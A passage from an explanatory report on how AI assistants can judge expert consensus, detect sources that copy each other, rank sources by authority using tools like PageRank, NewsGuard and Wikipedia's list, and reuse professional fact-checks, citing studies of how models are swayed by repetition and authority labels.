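The largest test is in medicine. In *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?*, Jung, Diniz and colleagues (2026) asked AI systems 268 questions that recent Cochrane reviews had answered. They split each system's answer into separate facts and compared these with the review. The F1 score runs from 0 to 1 and combines accuracy with coverage. When the researchers blocked access to Cochrane's reviews, so that the systems had to work from other evidence, the best of the eight original systems scored 0.337, and a newer model, GPT-6.1 Sol, scored 0.411.

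Jung and colleagues also tested three products that the public and doctors already use, this time without blocking anything. At least one fact contradicted the Cochrane review in 51% of answers from OpenEvidence, a service for clinicians, and in 56% of Google's AI Overviews. These rates sound worse than they are, because each answer contains many facts and one contradiction is enough to count it. The labels are also uncertain, since two doctors who checked a sample of facts agreed with each other only 69% of the time. But some of the errors are serious. In 18 of 20 cases the researchers examined closely, the system had found material and then combined it badly, for example by overstating evidence that was "very uncertain".

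These results give some support to deference. The system that scored 0.337 on its own reached 0.508 when it could look up Cochrane's conclusion. Part of that gain is automatic, because the test uses Cochrane's conclusions as the right answers. Still, an assistant that often misjudges how certain the evidence is will usually do better by finding a good review and reporting it faithfully than by writing its own.

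Assistants may also stop looking for evidence too early. *Does Recursive Knowledge Construction Help Agents Verify Consensus Claims in Science?* (2026) compared two general-purpose models with one trained to judge whether the evidence for a claim is sufficient. On average, the general-purpose models rated the same kinds of evidence as more sufficient, and the system searched longer when it used the trained model.

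Some fields have no single consensus. *Can LLMs extract scientific consensus?* (2026) used language models to map opinion on high-temperature superconductivity, where physicists still disagree about the mechanism. Agreement varied between families of materials and over time, and the paper's authors found it hard to agree among themselves. A single score for agreement across the whole field would hide these differences.

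### Choosing between experts

When experts disagree, a layperson usually can't settle the matter by studying the evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, proposes five other things a layperson can go by: the experts' arguments, the number of other experts on each side, the opinion of people qualified to judge expertise (which includes credentials), the experts' interests and biases, and their track records.

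An assistant can apply some of these tests better than most people can. A layperson who can't follow a technical argument may have to judge experts by how convincingly they answer objections, which a glib expert can do without being right. An assistant can often follow the argument itself, though a polished but wrong one may still persuade it. It can also look up many more past predictions. Goldman points out that checking a track record doesn't always require expertise. For example, few people can calculate the date of an eclipse, but anyone can see whether it happens when an astronomer predicted.

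Goldman's tests can conflict. Linus Pauling had about the best credentials a scientist can have and an excellent record in chemistry, but neither was much evidence of whether he was right about vitamin C and colds. A supplement seller who cites him has an obvious interest in the answer. The most useful test here is probably the track record of the method rather than the person, because pooled placebo-controlled trials have a good record on questions like this one.

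Goldman is most sceptical about numbers. If a guru has a thousand followers who believe whatever the guru says, their agreement adds nothing to the guru's own word. In terms of probability, a second expert's agreement is further evidence only if

P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is true) > P(second agrees | first believes it, and it is false)

For a follower who always agrees, both probabilities are 1, so the agreement is worthless as evidence.

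Coady, in *When experts disagree*, accepts that counting experts is often a bad idea but argues that opinions can add something even when they aren't independent. This seems to be true when followers choose their leader carefully. If fifty hospital pharmacists compare two rival reviews and all rely on the same one, their choice is some evidence that it is the better review, even though they copied its conclusion. A website editor who reposts the first press release they see adds no such evidence, because they haven't compared it with any others.

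### Counting sources that copy each other

The usual argument for trusting a majority is the jury theorem, which the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that each person is right more than half the time, and that they make their errors independently. A majority is then more likely to be right than any one of them, and the probability approaches 100% as the group grows. For five experts who are each right 70% of the time, the probability that at least three are right is

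10 × 0.7³ × 0.3² + 5 × 0.7⁴ × 0.3 + 0.7⁵ = 0.309 + 0.360 + 0.168 ≈ 84%

Now suppose that half the time all five simply repeat one source, which is also right 70% of the time. In those cases the majority is no better than that source, so the overall figure is

½ × 84% + ½ × 70% ≈ 77%

Adding more experts doesn't fix this. The majority of a hundred independent experts would almost never be wrong, but if half the time they all repeat one source that is right 70% of the time, the majority can be right at most ½ × 100% + ½ × 70% = 85% of the time. The theorem also implies that a majority is less reliable than its individual members when each is more likely to be wrong than right. If each person is right only 40% of the time, as might happen with a popular misconception, a majority of five is right 32% of the time.

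Copying matters most when everybody agrees. If the two answers seemed equally likely beforehand, the chance that the majority is right depends on how the five experts split:

| Split | If the experts are always independent | If they all repeat one source half the time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 99% | 74% |
| 4 to 1 | 93% | 93% |
| 3 to 2 | 70% | 70% |

In the right-hand column, a 4 to 1 split is better evidence than unanimity, because a single dissenter proves that the experts did not all copy that day, while most unanimous cases come from copying. Real sources are never this tidy, but an assistant that finds complete agreement among web pages has reason to check where the pages got their information before it becomes more confident.

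The same problem arises when AI systems check each other. *The Judge Knows When It Knows* (2026) asked AI judges to predict the results of A/B tests, in which a company tries out two versions of something on its customers. Judges with different models or prompts agreed with each other three to four times more strongly than with the real results. They seemed to share assumptions from training, so their agreement was weak evidence of what customers would do.

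Agreement between models can still be useful when the answer is in the text they are given. *Self-prompting and cross-model consensus enable reproducible data extraction from scientific literature* (2026) had models extract data from published papers. Adding runs from different models improved the results more than repeating one model, and agreement among the models also exposed mistakes in the reference data. Different models probably misread a paper in different ways, whereas in forecasting they are more likely to make the same guess.

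An assistant should count independent sources rather than web pages, though pages are easier to count. Schuster and colleagues' tests suggest that repetition alone can outweigh a model's preference for official sources. If ten pages give the same figure for a drug's side effects, but eight trace back to one agency's press release and the other two report separate studies, the assistant has about three sources. When pages don't cite anything, identical phrasing or an identical odd mistake suggests copying. Two studies that used different methods on different patients are stronger evidence than a long list of pages, because an error in one is less likely to be repeated in the other.

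### Replacing one's own reasons or adding to them

Once an assistant has found a real authority, it has to decide what to do with everything else it knows about the question. The philosopher Linda Zagzebski's Preemption Thesis, as *Epistemic Authority, Preemptive Reasons, and Understanding* (2015) states it, is that someone who learns that an authority believes a claim should adopt the belief and replace all their earlier reasons with a single one, that the authority believes it.

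According to Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *Epistemic Authority*, Zagzebski thinks people should defer to an authority only if they first judge conscientiously that doing so is more likely to give them a belief that survives their own reflection than working the matter out alone. Even a thermometer or a satnav can meet this condition. *Trust in Others and Self-Trust* (Zagzebski, 2017) defines conscientiousness as using one's faculties as well as one can to get at the truth, so trust in an authority ultimately rests on trust in oneself.

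Replacement makes sense because it prevents double counting. Suppose an assistant has read the Cochrane review on vitamin C and then comes across three of its 29 pooled comparisons, all favourable. If it treats them as extra evidence, it counts them twice and ignores the less favourable ones it didn't happen to find. The assistant does better to set the three aside, because Hemilä and Chalker had already weighed all 29 in the review.

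The case against replacement is strongest when the authority makes an absurd claim. Suppose an official page gives the maximum daily dose of paracetamol for adults as 40 grams because of a missing decimal point. The real limit is 4 grams, and 40 could easily kill. If the assistant has replaced everything it knows about paracetamol with the page's claim, it has no grounds to object. *Preemptive Authority* counts Zagzebski herself among the many philosophers who share the intuition that an obviously false statement is a good reason to doubt the expert who makes it. A defender of her view can reply that the page stops being an authority once it prints such a figure, but the assistant can only tell that the figure is absurd by using the knowledge it was supposed to have set aside.

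Jennifer Lackey treats experts more like advisers, whose testimony is strong evidence to weigh with everything else. In *To preempt or not to preempt*, she argues that people should neither always add an authority's reasons to their own nor always replace their own with them. Always adding leads to the double counting in the vitamin C example, and always replacing leads to the 40 grams.

An assistant can avoid both problems if it is instructed to depart from a review only over evidence the reviewers did not consider or a mistake they made. Signs of a slip, such as a dose ten times higher than on every other official page, count as such evidence, since the authority presumably didn't notice them. Smaller disagreements are harder. If the page listed 5 grams, the assistant couldn't easily tell a misprint from a deliberate change of policy, and the right response would depend on how often the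 assistant is right when it disagrees with such pages.

Replacing reasons with an expert's verdict can also leave the user with less understanding. A student who has worked out a proof should become more confident when her teacher confirms the theorem, but it would be odd for her to discard the proof and keep only the teacher's word. Likewise, an assistant that answers "Cochrane says no" has given the user a reliable belief, but the user will learn more if the assistant also explains what the trials found.

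### When a consensus is safe to treat as fact

Most consensus positions deserve some hedging, but an assistant that hedged on whether smoking causes cancer would mislead people. In *What is future-proof science?*, Vickers (2022) proposes a test for which claims need no hedging. The relevant scientific community must be large, international and diverse, and at least 95% of it must be willing to call the claim a scientific fact. Vickers says no claim that met these conditions has ever been overturned.

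The diversity requirement partly guards against correlated errors, since scientists with different training, methods and national traditions are less likely to share a blind spot. The rejection of continental drift fails the test because South African geologists never rejected the theory in the same way. Vickers deliberately ignores the underlying evidence because, as *Second Level Evidence for Future Proof Science* argues, the evidence for a major claim is too vast and specialised for any one scientist to master. This reason is weaker for AI systems, which can read far more than a person, although the results on Cochrane's reviews suggest that a system can read all the evidence and still weigh it badly.

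The 95% threshold is hard to apply in practice. In the COVID-19 survey that Vickers led, only 93.2% of respondents agreed that a virus causes the disease, which would fail his own test if taken literally. He and his colleagues suggest several explanations, including that some scientists object on principle to calling anything "beyond reasonable doubt", some like to be contrary, and some don't read the question properly. They therefore propose treating roughly 93% as the level that a solid consensus reaches in that kind of survey. This is sensible, but it means that an assistant can't judge every survey by whether it reaches 95%.

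The historical claim is also hard to check, because nobody polled scientists in 1900 or 1950. The 48 chromosomes may be a counterexample. Vickers could answer that few researchers had really examined the question, so the relevant community was small. That may be true, but then someone applying the test has to find out how many scientists checked a claim themselves and how many took it from a textbook, which an outsider often can't see.

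Vickers also offers a shortcut. If fewer than 95% of scientists accept a claim, signs of serious debate should be easy to find at conferences and in journals. An assistant can search for them in seconds. The test works less well where dissenters have reason to keep quiet, because journals may then show little debate even though experts disagree. It is most useful for identifying a limited set of claims that an assistant can state without qualification, such as that smoking causes cancer. It is not meant for working out how confident anyone should be in a claim that 80% of experts accept.

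### When researchers agree too early

A community of honest researchers who share all their evidence can still settle on the wrong answer. The philosopher Kevin Zollman used computer simulations to show how in *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007). For example, ten doctors might be choosing between an old treatment that cures half of all patients and a new one that in fact cures slightly more. Each doctor starts with a hunch, uses whichever treatment currently seems better, and updates her opinion as results come in.

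If all ten doctors see each other's results, they soon think alike. If the first few patients on the new treatment do badly by chance, every doctor may give it up. Nobody then produces the data that would correct the mistake, so it becomes permanent. If each doctor hears from only two neighbours, fewer doctors see the misleading results, and somebody is more likely to keep using the new treatment long enough to discover that it is better. Zollman found that less connected groups settled on the better option more often, but took longer to do it.

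Zollman later used stomach ulcers as a historical example. A 1954 study of more than 1,000 patients found no bacteria in their stomachs, probably because the researcher's stain did not show them well. Most doctors dropped the idea that bacteria cause ulcers. Barry Marshall and Robin Warren revived it only in the 1980s, and they turned out to be right.

Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (*In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?*, 2017) reran the model with different settings and found that restricting communication helps only when the problem is hard, meaning that the two options are nearly equal, the researchers are few and each round brings little data. In easier cases, groups that share everything are about as accurate and much faster. A few stubborn researchers, or a funder who pays for unpopular projects, can also keep a rival idea alive without restricting communication.

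Zollman's argument concerns people who produce evidence, and most users of an assistant don't. A patient with an ulcer in 1970 would have gained little from hearing that some doctors had once suspected bacteria, but a young researcher choosing a topic might have gained a lot. If thousands of researchers ask the same assistant which ideas are promising and all get the same summary, they become more like the group in which everybody hears everything, and an early mistake could become entrenched. An assistant could reduce that risk without misinforming patients by recommending the accepted treatment to them and also telling researchers who ask which rival explanations scientists abandoned after only one or two studies.

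## Ranking sources by authority

An assistant that has traced claims back to independent sources may still find that the sources disagree, and it then needs a way to decide which to believe. Part of the ranking happens before the model reads anything, because an assistant that searches the web usually gets its pages from a search engine that has already ranked them. The developer can also add publisher ratings or license content from particular publishers.

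### Links as votes

Google's founders, Sergey Brin and Larry Page, described the best-known ranking method, PageRank, in 1998. It treats a link as a vote for the page it leads to, and a vote counts for more if it comes from a page that ranks highly. A page's PageRank is the share of time someone would spend on it if they clicked a random link on each page 85% of the time and otherwise jumped to any page at random.

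Suppose the web has only three pages, which belong to a health agency, a hospital and a blog. The hospital links to the agency and the blog, the blog links to the agency, and the agency links to the hospital. Random jumps give each page 0.15 / 3 = 0.05, and links supply the rest:

agency = 0.05 + 0.85 × (hospital / 2 + blog)

hospital = 0.05 + 0.85 × agency

blog = 0.05 + 0.85 × (hospital / 2)

The solution is 0.40 for the agency, 0.39 for the hospital and 0.21 for the blog. The hospital and the blog each have one incoming link, but the hospital scores nearly twice as high because its link comes from the agency, which has the highest score and links to no other page.

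Computing these scores doesn't require checking whether any of the pages is accurate. A link that mocks a page counts as much as one that praises it, and site owners can create links to their own sites. If the blogger sets up ten empty pages that link to the blog, its score rises to 0.24 and the hospital's falls to 0.30. Google now combines links with many other signals, partly to catch such tricks.

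Under PageRank, everyone who publishes a link helps decide the ranking, so a site's owner has nobody to appeal to about a low ranking. Google lets owners ask for a review if its staff have penalised their site by hand, but not if the site simply ranks low.

### Google's human raters

Google also pays people to judge its search results. Google says that in a typical test, a rater compares the current results for a query with the results after a proposed change. Google uses the ratings to measure how well its systems work, but they don't directly move any page up or down.

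Google's guidelines for its search raters list experience, expertise, authoritativeness and trust as the qualities to consider in a page, with trust the most important. A patient can write a good page about living with diabetes from experience alone, but a page about insulin doses needs medical expertise. The standards are highest for subjects that Google calls "Your Money or Your Life", where bad information could harm society or someone's health, finances or safety. Search Engine Land's *Google search quality rater guidelines update* (2022) explained that expertise, authoritativeness and trust matter more than anything else on the most sensitive of these subjects. Google also tells raters to mark down harmful pages that contradict well-established expert consensus, so the results that an assistant retrieves already reflect some deference to experts.

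In September 2025 Google added examples about its AI Overviews to its guidelines for search quality raters (Search Engine Roundtable, *Google Search Quality Raters Guidelines Gains AI Overview & YMYL Definitions*, 2025). Google's John Mueller cautioned in May 2026 that the guidelines are "not a guide for search ranking". Search Engine Roundtable replied that they do describe the pages Google wants to rank. Both are probably right, because no single rating moves a page, but if engineers keep the changes that raters like, the results will gradually favour pages that meet the guidelines. Publishers can't appeal bad ratings because they never find out about them.

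### NewsGuard's scores

NewsGuard, a US company, employs journalists to score news sites from 0 to 100. NewsGuard's *Website Rating Process and Criteria* lists nine criteria, and a site gets either all of the points for a criterion or none:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Does not publish a significant amount of false or egregiously misleading content | 22 |
| Gathers and presents information responsibly | 18 |
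| Corrects errors effectively | 12.5 |
| Separates news from opinion | 12.5 |
| Avoids deceptive headlines | 10 |
| Discloses ownership and financing | 7.5 |
| Labels advertising | 7.5 |
| Names the people in charge and their conflicts of interest | 5 |
| Names its writers, with contact or biographical details | 5 |

NewsGuard calls a site "Generally Credible" from 75 points and "Credible with Exceptions" from 60, and it tells readers to be cautious with anything lower. A site that failed the first two criteria and passed the other seven would score 60. A developer who let an assistant use every site with at least 60 points could therefore admit one that seriously misleads its readers. The scores can also underrate a careful news site, though by less. One that hides its reporters' names to protect them from reprisals loses 5 points, which NewsGuard acknowledges as a weakness.

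NewsGuard gives publishers more opportunity to object than Google does. An analyst who expects to fail a site on any criterion contacts it for comment first, and a senior editor and both chief executives review the result. NewsGuard publishes the site's comments with the score and posts any later complaint on its own website. A publisher can also change its practices and ask for a new review. According to NewsGuard's *Updates to Ratings*, nearly a quarter of the sites it has rated changed something to get a higher score. However, NewsGuard judges these appeals itself, and some of the changes have little to do with accuracy. For example, a site can gain 7.5 points by saying more clearly who owns it.

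A NewsGuard score applies to a whole site, so it is only a starting point for judging a particular article. If a fact-checker has examined the claim itself, the fact-checker's verdict is more relevant.

### The dispute over political bias

Conservative critics say NewsGuard favours the left. Vazquez (2023), in *NewsGuard Ratings System STILL Heavily Biased in Favor of Left-Wing Media Outlets*, calculated that liberal outlets scored 25 points higher on average than right-leaning ones. The analysis appeared on NewsBusters, a site run by a conservative campaign group.

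Washington Free Beacon's *A Media Watchdog Is Helping To Train AI Models* made a more specific complaint in June 2026. NewsGuard gave 44.5 points to *China Daily*, which the Chinese Communist Party runs, and 20 to Newsmax, a conservative American outlet. Of the 24.5-point gap, 22 points come from the criterion on false content, which *China Daily* passed and Newsmax failed. (The Free Beacon has an interest in the matter, since NewsGuard gives it 80 points.)

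NewsGuard's chief operating officer, Matt Skibinski, replied that *China Daily* had not published false claims often enough to fail. NewsGuard counts a claim as false only if clear evidence contradicts it, and Skibinski conceded that China's control over information could hide some falsehoods. This is a serious flaw for an assistant, because a newspaper's clean record means little where the government stops people from checking its reporting. A score that doesn't account for this will make state media look more reliable than they are.

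In response to the charge of political bias, NewsGuard (2026) pointed out in a petition to the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) that Fox News scores higher than MSNBC and the conservative *Daily Caller* higher than the liberal *Daily Kos*. These pairs show that a conservative outlet can score well, but NewsGuard chose them, so they don't rule out bias. The 25-point average gap isn't proof of bias, because a fair rater would also have given the right-leaning sites in the sample lower scores if they published more false claims.

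Comparing NewsGuard with other raters is a better test. In 2023 Lin and colleagues compared six sets of expert ratings of news sites and found that they largely agreed. In a 2024 study in *Nature*, Mosleh and colleagues found that conservative Twitter users shared more links to low-quality news sites than liberal users did, even when groups made up only of Republicans had judged the sites' quality. This makes it less likely that a political bias shared by the experts explains the whole gap. An unbiased rater would therefore probably find some gap between left and right, though this doesn't show that 25 points is the right size.

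Individual ratings can still be wrong. NewsGuard accused the Free Beacon of falsely reporting a partnership between a voter registration group and a medical software company, saying the claim came from the company's satirical April Fools' Day post. It removed the accusation after the Free Beacon produced web pages describing the partnership, but it did not admit a mistake. The Daily Economy's *Who Fact Checks the Fact Checkers?* describes another case, in which a NewsGuard employee told an alternative-medicine blog that there was "no evidence" that COVID-19 came from a laboratory in Wuhan and suggested that NewsGuard would mark the site down. The blog had made other dubious claims, but the origin of the virus is still in dispute. A rater who treats the current majority view as settled can penalize a site for raising a reasonable question.

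The US government has taken the critics' side. In May 2025 the FTC demanded NewsGuard's records. NewsGuard sued in February 2026, calling the demand retaliation for its journalism, which the FTC denies. According to U.S. Press Freedom Tracker's *FTC demands records from NewsGuard about its media ratings*, the agency dropped the demand in April after settling with three large advertising companies. The settlement bars them from steering clients' money according to outlets' "adherence to journalistic standards or ethics" unless the client explicitly asks. A judge refused to block the FTC's measures while the case continued, and an appeals court has since heard NewsGuard's challenge, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Probes NewsGuard Over Harm From FTC Orders*. A rater under such pressure might soften its scores, and a developer that relied on them might not notice.

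So far, NewsGuard's scores for American outlets seem to have had little direct effect on the leading assistants. Anthropic and Microsoft told the Free Beacon they don't train on NewsGuard's data, while OpenAI and Google didn't respond. Skibinski said AI companies license only NewsGuard's data on Russian, Chinese and Iranian sources. The clearest exception is NewsGuard's own chatbot, launched in June 2026, which answers only from 12,000 publishers that NewsGuard's journalists have vetted.

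An assistant that doesn't use NewsGuard's ratings can still be biased in how it ranks sources. Yang and Menczer (2024), in *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings*, asked eight models from OpenAI, Google and Meta to rate news outlets. The models agreed closely with each other but only moderately with human experts, and by default they leaned towards liberal outlets. A developer who rejects a published rating because it may be biased could end up relying on the model's own unpublished rating, which has the same fault and which outlets can't appeal.

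### Wikipedia's list of sources

Wikipedia's volunteer editors keep a public list of sources they have repeatedly argued about. They classify each as generally reliable, generally unreliable or somewhere in between, and they "deprecate" the worst, which means editors should almost never cite them. In 2017, for example, they decided to stop using the *Daily Mail* in most cases. They judge a source mainly by its reputation for checking facts and correcting mistakes.

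Unlike NewsGuard, Wikipedia's editors can give an outlet different ratings for different subjects. They consider Fox News generally unreliable on politics and science but generally reliable on other news. In medicine they follow a separate guideline that prefers systematic reviews to single trials and press reports. An editor writing about vitamin C should cite the Cochrane review in preference to even a good newspaper's article. An assistant also needs to judge sources by subject, since a source's record on one subject may be a poor guide to its record on another.

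Anyone can ask the editors to reconsider a rating, including the publisher's own staff if they disclose who they are. A volunteer closes the discussion, in principle by weighing the arguments rather than counting votes. This makes the reasoning behind each rating unusually easy to inspect. But the outcome can depend on which volunteers take part. The list also leaves out most of the world's sources because nobody has argued about them, so a developer has no reason to count a source's absence against it.

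Wikipedia probably affects assistants even if no developer loads its list of sources, because models learn from its articles, which cite the sources that editors approve of. Nobody seems to have measured this effect.

### Licences and what AI search cites

Commercial agreements can also determine which sources an assistant uses. *ChatGPT draws more on GB News, Al Jazeera, and Marie Claire*, from the British think tank IPPR, reports that ChatGPT used the *Guardian* in 58% of its answers and the *Telegraph* in 4%. ChatGPT cited the broadcaster GB News in 3% of answers and the BBC in even fewer. Google's AI Overviews, by contrast, used the BBC for 52.5% of news queries.

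The difference has little to do with reliability. The *Guardian* has a licensing agreement with OpenAI, while the BBC has tried to block AI companies from using its work. Licences can't explain everything, since the *Guardian* was also the most common source in Google's Gemini, at 53%. But an assistant can't cite articles it has no access to, and a user who sees no BBC links may wrongly conclude that the BBC had nothing relevant. AI companies and publishers decide access on commercial grounds, and a small publisher with no licence has little bargaining power.

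The marketing software company SE Ranking checked which pages Google's AI Overviews cited for more than 50,000 health searches made in Germany. YouTube was cited most, ahead of every hospital and government site, although it accounted for only about 4% of citations. Hospitals and doctors also post on YouTube, so this is less alarming than it sounds. Counting citations by website can mislead because one site can host both a cardiologist's lecture and a supplement seller's advertisement, which is why NewsGuard doesn't score platforms like YouTube.

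AI answers don't appear to cite worse sources than ordinary search does. NPR's *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026) describes an audit with NewsGuard that compared the two. In most cases, AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as search results linked to them, and the chatbots failed less often than the search engines. But the audit defined failure differently for each. A chatbot failed if, for example, it repeated a false claim or didn't challenge one in the question, while a search engine failed if the relevant links on its first page offered only false information.

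The available sources can matter more than the way an assistant ranks them. Lin and Blachez (2026) tested 11 AI tools for NewsGuard on ten false claims that favoured China. The tools repeated the claims 33% of the time in Mandarin and 24% in English. Lin and Blachez attribute the difference to the influence of Chinese state media on Mandarin-language websites. If one government controls most of the established outlets in a language, an assistant that prefers established outlets will repeat that government's views more often.

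### How models rank sources unprompted

Models also have their own preferences among the pages they retrieve. Schuster and colleagues had models choose between conflicting tables attributed to different sources. Overall, the models favoured government bodies, then newspapers, then individuals. If a model gives answer A a probability of 50% when neither table has a source, and 70% when A is attributed to a civil registry and B to a social media user, its preference for the registry is 70 − 50 = 20 percentage points. The researchers showed each pair of tables in both orders because models also tend to favour an answer for its position.

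All the models favoured newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. A person's age, gender or academic title made little difference. Popularity is a poor guide to accuracy, and followers can be bought, so a model that relies on popularity is easy to mislead.

A developer can't reliably discover these preferences by asking the model. Schuster and colleagues also asked the models directly which of two sources was more credible. In 139 of 195 comparisons, the models gave the same ranking as in the main test but with a stronger preference, and in 38 they clearly reversed it. Similarly, *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts* (2026) found that models rated human experts as more trustworthy than algorithms but tended to choose the algorithm when they had to pick one to make a prediction, even if the experts had performed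 better.

Repetition was stronger than any of the preferences for official sources. Schuster and colleagues set a government body against social media users and varied how the users' claim appeared:

| What the model saw | Average shift in preference | Which side models favoured |
|---|---|---|
| Two users, each with a copy of the same table | 34 points | The users |
| One user, with the table printed twice | 30 points | The user |
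| Two users, named together above one table | 6 points | The government |

A second user had almost no effect unless the table appeared twice, so the models were responding mainly to repeated text and hardly at all to the number of people who supported it. An assistant should do nearly the opposite. Telling the models to assess credibility and ignore simple repetition helped, but usually not enough to restore the original ranking.

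Further training worked better. Schuster and colleagues kept one copy of a small model, Gemma 3 4B, unchanged and trained a second copy to imitate it. The second copy had to give the answers that the first gave without repetition, even when one of the tables appeared twice. Training reduced this quantity:

loss = 0.2 × D(original, new copy without repetition) + 0.8 × D(original, new copy with repetition)

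D measures how far the new copy's probabilities are from those of the original, which never receives the repeated table. The first term preserves the model's existing preferences, and the second, with four times the weight, trains it to ignore the repetition.

Before this training, the model preferred a government source to an unnamed one by 29.6 points, and repeating the unnamed claim shifted that preference by 45.9 points, enough to reverse it. After the training, and with a prompt that also told the model to consider credibility, the preference was 21.5 points (73% of the original) and repetition shifted it by only 9.6 points (79% less than before). This correction also worked on kinds of sources that the team had left out of the training.

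A drawback of the method is that the trained model also gave less weight to repetition when two different users presented the same table, although two people who had checked a fact independently would be better evidence than one. In the experiment, deleting duplicate tables would have been a simpler solution. On the real web, it is much harder to tell a copy from an independent report, and a model that ignored all repetition would lose useful evidence.

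The correction also preserves whatever ranking the model started with, good or bad. Schuster and colleagues don't claim that government sources should always rank first, noting that interest groups can capture institutions and that individuals from marginalised groups are sometimes more credible than the institutional account.

### When the label is wrong

A model that trusts authoritative sources can go wrong when someone merely claims to be one. Bajaj and Tiganj (2026), in *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, gave four models yes-or-no questions and told them how others had answered. The prompts attributed these answers to friends, domain experts or other language models. Half of the supplied answers were wrong, whatever the label. When nine supposed respondents all gave the wrong answer, the models followed them this often:

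| Type of question | Nine experts | Nine language models |
|---|---|---|
| Reading comprehension | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| Multi-step reasoning | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| Moral judgement | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about as much influence as other language models. The effect is clearest in the reading questions, because the model was given a relevant passage and got 88% to 90% of the answers right without help. The word "experts" made it much more likely to abandon a correct answer.

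In a second test, one expert and one language model gave opposite answers. The models being tested changed their original answer in only 7% to 13% of cases, but when they did, they moved towards the expert 81% to 95% of the time.

This isn't clearly over-deference, because agreement among nine real experts is strong evidence. If each was right 90% of the time and they worked independently, their agreement would multiply the odds in favour of their answer by 9⁹, or about 387 million. In the one model where Bajaj and Tiganj could measure the effect, nine experts who gave the wrong answer to a reading question typically shifted the odds by a factor of about 2,900, compared with 40 for nine language models. A model that believed the prompt could reasonably have shifted further. It was wrong to believe that the experts existed, but it had no way to check.

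In medicine, a convincing format can have the same effect as a label. Omar and colleagues tested 20 models in a *Lancet Digital Health* study and found that they accepted false medical claims more often from realistic hospital discharge notes than from social media conversations (Reuters, *Medical misinformation more likely to fool AI if source appears legitimate*, 2026). The study used 3.4 million prompts, which included real discharge notes, health myths from social media and 300 clinician-approved scenarios, according to *Multilayered Epistemic Disruption in AI-Driven Health Misinformation*.

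The notes and the social media posts differed in content as well as source. A discharge note surrounds a false instruction with accurate clinical detail, while the posts repeat popular myths that models may already have seen corrected. Eyal Klang, who co-led the study, blamed the wording, saying that AI systems can treat "confident medical language as true by default". But the researchers also added various faulty arguments to the prompts. Most made the models less likely to accept a claim, while an appeal to authority made them more likely to accept it. Larger models generally did better.

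Labels don't affect every judgement in this way. *Label Over Logic?* (2026) tested 505 people and three newer models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, on comments that contained logical fallacies. People were more easily taken in when a comment was labelled as written by a human, while the models were much less affected. But the test compared human authors with AI, and the fallacies were visible in the text. A model has more reason to rely on a label when it can't judge the claim from the text alone.

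A developer can reduce the risk by basing an assistant's ranking on evidence that is hard to fake. The address the system fetched a page from is better evidence of who published it than a mention of a doctor or a ministry in the text. A discharge note that a patient pastes into a chat has no such address, and the assistant should usually assume it is genuine. It can still compare any dangerous instruction in the note with an independent source, such as the drug's official dosing information, and tell the patient to call the hospital if the two disagree.

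## Using professional fact-checks

Professional fact-checkers are journalists who pick claims that are already circulating, look for evidence and publish a verdict. The Duke Reporters' Lab's *2026 census* (Ryan, 2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide. An assistant that finds a relevant fact-check gets evidence somebody has already gathered, but it still has to work out whether the fact-checker examined the claim the user is asking about.

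### From a claim to a published verdict

Suppose a million people watch a supplement seller's video that says "Vitamin C prevents colds". Fact-checkers can't check everything, so they usually pick claims that spread widely, could do harm and can be true or false, which rules out opinions. A fact-checker who picks this one might ask the seller for evidence, find the Cochrane review and propose a rating to her editors. At PolitiFact, an American fact-checking site, three editors vote for one of six ratings: True, Mostly True, Half True, Mostly False, False or Pants on Fire. The claim might get "Mostly False", since the review did find a benefit for runners and soldiers.

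PolitiFact puts the burden of proof on the speaker and judges a statement by the information available when the speaker made it. A "False" rating can therefore mean that the speaker had no good evidence, and the rating may stay the same after new evidence appears. An assistant that reads "False" as "disproved", or treats a verdict from 2020 as current, goes beyond what the fact-checker concluded.

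Fact-checkers can make their verdicts readable by software with ClaimReview, a short piece of code that readers of the page don't see. It is part of Schema.org, a shared set of labels for web pages, as Full Fact's *The web just got a little harder to trust* (2025) explains. For the seller's video, the code might contain:

| Field | Content |
|---|---|
| Claim | "Vitamin C prevents colds" |
| Who made it and where | The seller, with a link to the video |
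| Verdict | "Mostly False" |
| Position on the scale | 3, where 1 is Pants on Fire and 6 is True |
| Who checked it and when | The fact-checker's name, the date and a link to the article |

The table has no row for the reasons behind a verdict, so an assistant that reads only the code can defer to the verdict or ignore it, but has to open the article to weigh the evidence. The code doesn't prove that a fact-check is good, either. Farber (2017) reported that Google at the time let any organisation take part by adding the code, while Facebook worked only with fact-checkers it had selected.

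Fact-checkers have tagged more than 250,000 articles this way, according to Poynter (2025). Google used to highlight them in its search results but began phasing this out in June 2025, saying its tests had shown no effect on traffic to the pages. Fact-checkers objected that their work would be one result among many. Other companies can still use the code, and some fact-checkers use it to supply fact-checks to chatbots.

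### Matching a verdict to new wording

Users seldom repeat a claim word for word, so a system has to recognise the same claim in different words. A common method turns each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and compares the lists:

similarity = (**a** · **b**) / (|**a**| × |**b**|)

Here **a** and **b** are the embeddings of the user's question and of a stored fact-check. The score is close to 1 when the texts are about the same thing and close to 0 when they are unrelated. The system retrieves the fact-checks with the highest scores.

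*Large Language Models Require Curated Context for Reliable Political Fact-Checking* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes such a system, built from summaries of 24,451 PolitiFact articles. The right summary was among the first three results for 96% of claims and among the first six for 98%. Retrieval would probably be less accurate in real use, because the researchers searched with each claim as PolitiFact had recorded it, and every claim had a matching article in the database. Users may paraphrase a claim badly or ask about one that nobody has checked.

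Similarity of subject also isn't enough to carry a verdict over from one claim to another:

| Claim already checked | New claim | Likely mistake |
|---|---|---|
| "Vitamin C prevents colds" | "Vitamin C doesn't prevent colds" | The system applies the verdict to the opposite claim |
| "Vitamin C prevents colds" | "Vitamin C prevents colds in marathon runners" | The system misses the exception |
| "Vitamin C prevents colds" | "Ascorbic acid keeps the sniffles away" | The system finds no match |
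| "This video shows the May march" | "This video shows the September march" | The system misses the changed date |

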